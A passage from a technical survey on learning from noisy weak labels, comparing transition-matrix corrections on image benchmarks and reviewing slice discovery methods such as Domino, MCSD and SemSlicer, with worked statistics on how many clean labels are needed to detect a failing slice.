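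DivideMix identifies labels that are probably wrong and treats their inputs as unlabelled, without using a transition matrix. It did better than every matrix method in the table, and adding input-dependent matrices improved it by only 0.15 points. On Food101N, a set of food photographs with about 20% wrong labels, the same addition improved it by 1.2 points, from 84.4% to 85.6%.

Progressive correction reached 74.0% on Clothing1M, but Zhang and colleagues trained on a more balanced subset of about 260,000 images, so this figure does not belong in the table. On ANIMAL-10N, a set of photographs of easily confused animals in which about 8% of the labels are wrong, their procedure raised accuracy from 79.4% to 83.4%.

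The labels people gave to CIFAR images provide the clearest test on human errors. Li and colleagues added their causal matrix to ProMix, a method that selects examples whose labels are probably correct and gradually selects more.

| Human labels | ProMix | ProMix with causal matrix |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 97.50% | 97.49% |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 97.23% | 97.29% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | 96.02% | 96.16% |
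| CIFAR-100N, fine classes | 73.62% | 73.66% |

The largest change is 0.14 points. A method that already handles these errors well seems to gain almost nothing from the matrix, even though the statistical tests described earlier reject class-conditional noise on both datasets.

The five studies here that report results all use images, and none trains a student on labels made by a weaker model. The closest evidence comes from the graph benchmark with GPT-4o-mini, where class-level correction had mixed results. It doesn't show whether a matrix that varies with the input would have done better.

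The artificial-noise experiments also lack a strong pretrained student, which is what a weak model usually supervises. Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on pretrained features, ignoring the noise, and it scored 98.2% on CIFAR-10 with 30% input-dependent noise and 74.7% with 50%. In the runs by Cheng and colleagues, the best matrix method scored 90.7% and 73.8% with a network that had not been pretrained. Because the features differ, we can't tell from these numbers whether a matrix helps. A correction could add less than two points to the pretrained student's score with 30% noise, but far more with 50%. Testing these corrections on the same pretrained features with 50% noise would show whether they improve the score.

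## Slice discovery for locating where weak labels fail

The corrections in the last two sections rely mostly on a weak supervisor's own labels to infer how its errors vary, and they fail where most of those labels are wrong. With a sample of clean labels, one can find these places by searching for groups of inputs on which the supervisor does badly. Researchers call such a group a slice if its members share a recognisable feature, such as a topic or a style of photograph.

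*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the slice discovery task. Given a set of inputs, their clean labels and a model's outputs, the task is to find coherent groups, each united by one human concept, on which the model's accuracy is lower than on all other inputs by more than a chosen margin. In the paper's example, a model detects collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, so the model learns to recognise the drain and misses collapsed lungs in patients without one.

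Most of this research aims to find faults in finished models, but the same methods can be applied to a weak supervisor because it is also a model, with the weak labels as its outputs. Within one true class, a slice with a clearly higher error rate than the rest contradicts the class-conditional assumption. A person can check a slice's description and error rate, whereas the trust functions described earlier score labels one at a time.

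### How Domino finds and names a slice

Domino works in three steps:

1. Embed. A pretrained model turns each input into a list of numbers z. Domino uses models such as CLIP, which place images and text in the same space, so that a photograph lies near phrases that describe it.
2. Slice. A mixture model sorts the inputs into groups using z, the clean label y and the model's output ỹ, which for a weak supervisor is the weak label.
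3. Describe. Domino averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. Out of thousands of candidate phrases, it returns the one that best matches the difference.

In the second step, each group j has a share of the data P(j), a bell-shaped distribution of embeddings, a table of how often each true class occurs, and a table of how often each output occurs. The fitting procedure chooses all of these to maximise

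Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)ᵞ · P(ỹᵢ | j)ᵞ.

With γ = 0, the groups depend only on how similar the inputs are. A larger γ favours groups whose members share a true class and an output, such as negative reviews labelled positive. A group in which the two tables differ must contain errors. For example, if 90% of a group's reviews are negative and 70% have the label "positive", at least 60% of the labels are wrong.

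Domino needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for a supervisor available only through an online service. The supervisor's own internal features would often be a worse basis for the search. On natural photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that embeddings from large pretrained models beat the internal features of the classifier under test by nearly 15 percentage points. The gap was much smaller for slices caused by a misleading cue, presumably because a classifier that relies on a cue also represents it. A small model that misses sarcasm may not separate sarcastic reviews from sincere ones in its own features, so features from a stronger model seem the better choice.

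### Recovering planted slices

To measure how often slice discovery works, the researchers built 1,235 test cases in which they already knew the slice. The inputs were photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case had one of three causes of failure:

- Rare slices, where one kind of input makes up only 1% to 10% of its class in the training data.
- Correlation slices, where the class usually occurs together with something else, as collapsed lungs do with chest drains.
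- Noisy-label slices, where up to 30% of the training labels for one kind of input are wrong.

Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, about 12 percentage points more than the best earlier method. It ranked the correct name or a synonym first for 35% of the rare slices in photographs, 41% of the correlation slices and 39% of the noisy-label slices. Some of the apparent failures may be real discoveries, because a trained model can have weak spots that nobody planted. The evaluation therefore also included simulated models whose other errors were random.

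Noisy-label slices most closely resemble weak supervision because the model under test, like a weak supervisor's student, was trained on labels that were less accurate for one kind of input. However, most labels in the slice were still correct.

On correlation slices, one comparison method that grouped inputs by their cell in the confusion matrix did better than Domino's mixture model. The cause of the errors in these slices corresponds almost exactly to one kind of error, so sorting by true class and output is enough. On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, an average of 64% of Domino's ten top-ranked inputs belonged to the planted slice, about twice the figure for the next best method.

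### Do people draw the right conclusion from a slice?

The shared feature of a planted slice is known in advance, but in practice someone has to look at a group of inputs and work out what they have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people get this right. Their 15 participants were computer science students with some machine learning experience. The model identified objects in everyday photographs, and the study covered five kinds of object, including giraffes, trains and broccoli.

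Each participant saw 12 slices, each represented by 20 photographs, and wrote a hypothesis about where the model fails, such as "broccoli on pizza". A third of the slices came from Domino, a third from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and a third were random samples of the model's errors. The researchers then collected up to 40 photographs that fitted each hypothesis. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the same object in general.

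| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Photographs that fitted the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

For correct hypotheses, only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. For the number of fitting photographs, both Domino and PlaneSpot differed significantly from random errors. The percentages cover 136 of the 180 hypotheses, because the researchers could not find 15 matching photographs for the others. Hypotheses about very rare groups were probably among those left out, so the success rate for such groups is uncertain.

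Coherent slices were no more likely than slices in general to lead to a correct hypothesis. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted the description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Participants also interpreted the same slice differently. Three people saw each slice, and all three agreed on only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices and all three disagreed on 30%.

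Johnson and colleagues suggest that coherence is misleading because slice discovery favours high error rates, so it can pick the errors out of a group on which the model does well overall. Suppose a weak supervisor mislabels 15% of all reviews but only 100 of 1,000 headphone reviews. A search could return 80 of those errors and 20 correctly labelled headphone reviews. This slice is coherent and has an 80% error rate, but it would be wrong to conclude that the supervisor fails on headphones. Discarding the weak labels of all headphone reviews would remove 900 correct labels along with the 100 wrong ones.

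### Testing every input that fits a concept

The problem disappears if the test covers every input that fits the description, including those the model got right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool in which the user names a concept and a language model finds all the matching texts in a dataset. In one configuration, SemSlicer turns the concept into a question such as "Is the text related to Muslims?", has GPT-4 answer it for eight examples, and gives these to a smaller model, which answers the question for every text. For 6,000 online comments, this costs about $1.70 per concept, compared with the paper's estimate of $432 for crowd workers.

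SemSlicer was tested on 26 slices whose members were already known. A model's accuracy was significantly below average on seven of them. Repeating the tests with the members SemSlicer found flagged the same seven slices, plus one false alarm. Each test used a threshold of 0.05, with no correction for running 26 tests. Two of the seven slices had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, so they would not pass the corrected threshold of 0.002.

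The false alarm came from mistakes about which texts belong to the slice. On a set of hateful comments about gay people, the model's accuracy was 70.6% on the known members and 63.8% on the members SemSlicer identified. Such mistakes can also hide a weak slice. If a slice has a 60% error rate and other inputs have 15%, but only half of the inputs assigned to the slice belong there, the observed error rate is 37.5%. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) uses CLIP to assign images to named attributes, then corrects the error rates for wrong assignments. In its simulations, the correction was unnecessary when CLIP's labels were good but mattered when they were medium or bad.

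A tool like this can test only the concepts that someone thinks of, so the SemSlicer paper describes automatic discovery as a complementary source of hypotheses. The model that assigns examples to a slice must also be able to recognise the concept. The small model that misses sarcasm may be unable to identify sarcastic reviews, so a stronger model would have to do it, perhaps the student itself before training.

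*GH-ESD* (2025) combines both stages for tasks such as locating objects in images. It generates hypotheses, then scores how well each object fits each hypothesis, whether or not the model handled the object correctly. A hypothesis counts as a systematic weakness only if the error rate rises steadily as the fit improves. In the headphone example, this test would reject the slice because the reviews that fit best would have an error rate near 10%.

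### Choosing errors that lie close together

Domino does not measure coherence directly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) provides a measure based on nearest neighbours. It links each input to the inputs with the most similar embeddings, setting q(i, j) to 1 if i is linked to j and 0 otherwise. The compactness of a slice is the number of links between its members divided by the number of members.

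The name refers to the idea that images or texts occupy a thin, curved surface (a manifold) inside the space of possible embeddings. Following links stays on that surface, while a straight line may leave it. On a dataset of faces, compactness was higher for blond men than for blond people or for men, as expected for a more specific group. The variance of the embeddings was also higher for blond men than for blond people, so using variance to measure coherence would wrongly rank the narrower group as less coherent.

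Their method, MCSD, gives every input a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights that maximise

Σᵢ wᵢ lᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ q(i, j),

where lᵢ is the model's loss on input i. The weights may add up to at most a fixed fraction of the number of inputs, and the inputs with the highest weights form the slice. For example, take two sets of 20 inputs and count each error as a loss of 1. The first set consists entirely of errors that share no links, so it scores 20. The second has only 14 errors, but each member links to five others in the set, so it scores 14 + 100λ. The second set wins if λ is above 0.06.

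Yu and colleagues compared MCSD with three other methods on the 886 public cases from Domino's benchmark. The table gives the percentage of the ten highest-ranked inputs that belonged to the planted slice.

| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Noisy-label slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

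Yu and colleagues also report that MCSD's slices are the most compact, but that is weaker evidence because compactness is what the method maximises.

MCSD also works on text. A model that detects toxic comments recognised 61% of them overall but only 25% of those in the slice that MCSD found. ChatGPT compared ten comments from the slice with ten other toxic comments and described the slice as critical of conservatism and protective of marginalised groups. This description is a hypothesis, and Johnson and colleagues found that such hypotheses are often wrong. MCSD selects for high loss even more directly than Domino does, so it can also pick the errors out of a group that the model mostly gets right. Measuring the model's accuracy on all toxic comments that defend marginalised groups would show whether MCSD did that here.

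### Methods from late 2025 and 2026

*CB-SLICE* (2026) addresses the difficulty of describing a slice by using a model that predicts from named concepts, which can then help explain its errors. It also offers a criterion for how many slices to look for, which earlier work often decided by rule of thumb. However, someone has to supply the concepts and train the model. For a weak supervisor that already exists, the explanation would describe the concept model instead of the supervisor, unless the two make similar errors.

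*AIA²* (2026) groups texts by both their embeddings and the model's behaviour, then generates extra training data for the groups with many errors. It repeats the grouping as training changes the model. Its measure of behaviour includes the loss on correctly labelled words, so it too needs clean labels. *CASPER* (2026) applies slices to regression testing, which checks whether changing a system built on a language model has broken something that used to work.

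*BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for groups of text on which two language models perform differently, because "correct" is hard to define for generated text. Comparing the weak supervisor with the strong student this way might turn up candidate slices without clean labels. The comparison would miss slices on which both models make the same mistake, and clean labels would still be needed to tell which model is right where they differ.

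All the benchmarks above supply plenty of clean labels, and most of the newer methods also rely on them. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) reduces the human work in a different step, deciding whether an input belongs to a slice. Its algorithm selects the comments whose membership is most uncertain, and a person labels whether they belong. For comments that readers marked "disagree", a classifier predicted membership with 85.8% accuracy using 250 of the 12,504 available membership labels. Slices about identity, such as comments mentioning women or Christians, needed a few hundred labels, while results for the "sad" slice hardly improved with fewer than 1,000. The method assumes that every comment already has a clean toxicity label, which weak supervision lacks.

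### From a clean sample to the unlabelled pool

Applied to a weak supervisor, slice discovery would go as follows:

1. Draw a random sample from the pool of inputs, obtain clean labels for it, and mark where the weak labels are wrong.
2. Search the sample for slices with a high error rate, preferably within each true class.
3. Describe each slice, and check the description on new clean labels.
4. Assign the rest of the pool to the slices that pass.

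The last step needs care with Domino because its groups depend partly on the clean label. The pool has no clean labels, so reviews have to be assigned by their embedding and weak label. Suppose the slice consists of sarcastic complaints that the supervisor labelled positive. Some sincere praise would also end up in the slice, because it uses similar words and has the same label. Having a strong model check each review against a written description of the slice may separate the two better.

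Someone could also reverse the first two steps by dividing the pool into groups before obtaining any clean labels, using clusters of embeddings or a list of concepts, and then measuring the error rate in each group. The study of language-model annotators on graphs formed its clusters without labels. This approach may miss a weak slice that cuts across the groups, but it fixes the candidate slices in advance, which makes the statistics much simpler.

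### How many clean labels it takes to detect a slice

Suppose the supervisor mislabels 60% of one slice, which holds 3% of the pool, and 15% of everything else. The slice is one of 50 candidates, all fixed before anyone saw the clean labels. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, we test each candidate at a significance level of 0.05/50 = 0.001.

A random sample of 100 clean labels includes about three from the slice. At the ordinary 15% error rate, the supervisor would get all three wrong with probability 0.15³ = 0.0034, so the slice fails the test even if all three are errors. A sample of 500 includes about 15 from the slice, and the supervisor is wrong on about nine of them. The probability of nine or more errors in 15 at the ordinary rate is 0.00008, so the slice passes. It would also pass with eight errors (0.0006), but not with seven (0.0036).

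The number of labels that fall in the slice varies, and so does the number of errors among them. Allowing for both gives these chances of detection:

| Random clean labels | Expected number in the slice | Chance that the slice passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 5% |
| 500 | 15 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 98% |

Some researchers set a minimum group size for the same reason. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* leaves out groups of human raters with fewer than 30 annotations. Under that rule, a slice that makes up 3% of the data would require about 1,000 clean labels in total.

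The threshold of 0.001 is valid only because the 50 candidates did not depend on the clean labels. A discovery method searches those labels for groups that contain many errors, so the groups it returns will have high error rates even if the errors are random. Suppose the search in effect compares 10,000 overlapping groups of 15 inputs. At the ordinary 15% error rate, each group has a probability of 0.0006 of containing eight or more errors, so about six groups would do so by chance. Dividing 0.05 by the number of slices returned does not correct for this, because the divisor has to be the number of groups the search could have returned, which is usually unknown.

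Testing the candidate slices on a fresh sample solves the problem, since luck in the first sample does not carry over to the second. The new labels can also come from the candidate slices alone. If the search returns five candidates, labeling 15 new examples from each takes 75 labels, and the significance threshold rises to 0.01. Seven errors in 15 are then enough to meet the threshold, and a slice with a 60% error rate has a 90% chance of producing at least that many. But the search must first find the slice. In an initial sample of 100, two errors from the slice would be mixed with about 14 or 15 from elsewhere, so a clustering method would have very little evidence of the slice.

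Passing this test shows that the error rate in the slice is above 15%. Lasting harm to a student model depends on whether wrong labels outnumber right ones. A sample of 15 labels with nine errors is too small to determine this, because the 95% interval for the error rate runs from 32% to 84%. If the true rate is 60%, ruling out a rate of one half with reasonable confidence would take at least 100 clean labels from the slice.

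### What to do with the weak labels in a bad slice

The obvious remedy is to give the slice its own transition matrix. Suppose the classes are clearly separated and the supervisor mislabels 60% of each class in the slice, so that the noisy posterior of the true class is 0.4. Correction with an error rate of e gives

(0.4 − e) / (1 − 2e).

At e = 0.6 this equals 1, the right answer. At e = 0.45 it is −0.5, which puts the input in the wrong class with full confidence. Both values of e lie well inside the interval from 15 clean labels. When the error rate is near one half, a slice-level matrix therefore needs many more clean labels to be safe.

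Another option is to replace labels that disagree with those of neighbouring examples. *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (2022) compares this with leaving those examples out. When most labels on a group of hard inputs are wrong, relabelling turns the few correct ones into errors, as Progressive Label Correction does. In the paper's experiments, relabelling mostly failed to improve the training set.

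Leaving out all the weak labels in the slice avoids both risks. In the detection example, this removes 3% of the pool, and 40% of the discarded labels are correct. The student must then generalize to those inputs from the rest of the pool and from pretraining. If it cannot, people could label part of the slice by hand, which takes far fewer labels than labelling random inputs until enough of them fall in the slice.

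### Slice discovery on actual weak labels

Few published studies have tried to apply slice discovery to weak labels. The most direct attempt is a short experiment by Shin, Cromp and colleagues (2023) in *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision*. They study labelling functions, which are simple rules or pretrained models that each label part of a dataset. A separate model combines the functions' votes into one label per input, called a pseudolabel.

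Their evidence supports the idea that such functions fail on particular groups. On census records, a function's accuracy declined with distance from the inputs where it worked best. One function was right on 90% to 100% of one group and on 60% to 70% of another. In their model of these errors, accuracy at distance d from the best point is

1 / (1 + exp(−2θ / (1 + d))),

where θ measures the function's quality and cannot be negative. With θ = 1.5, accuracy is 95% at the best point and 65% at a distance of 4, and it approaches one half far away. Like GLAD, the model with item difficulty described earlier, this rules out groups on which a function is usually wrong.

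Their correction estimates each function's accuracy in two groups, using only the functions' outputs. Where a function is clearly worse in one group, the correction gives each input there the label that the function gave to the most similar input in the better group. Some versions first shift the worse group's features to match those of the better one. With groups known in advance, the version without a shift raised accuracy on bank marketing records from 67.4% to 87.6%, but one version with a shift lowered accuracy on the census records from 71.7% to 56.0%. The researchers attribute that drop to how the features encode categories.

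For datasets without known groups, Shin and colleagues used Domino to find two slices and then applied three versions of the same correction. On a mushroom dataset, the best version raised the F1 score from 0.866 to 0.935, but the worst lowered it to 0.790. On another set of census records, the original score was 0.551, and the corrected scores ranged from 0.547 to 0.568. Choosing the best version for a new dataset would require clean labels.

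The experiment also differs from slice discovery as defined above because Domino received no clean labels. The researchers used pseudolabels instead, and the combining model's probabilities as the outputs under test. If each pseudolabel is the most probable class, it never contradicts those probabilities, so the search can find only inputs where the combining model is uncertain. Reviews containing "just great" that every function confidently labels positive would look like a group without errors, even if they were sarcastic.
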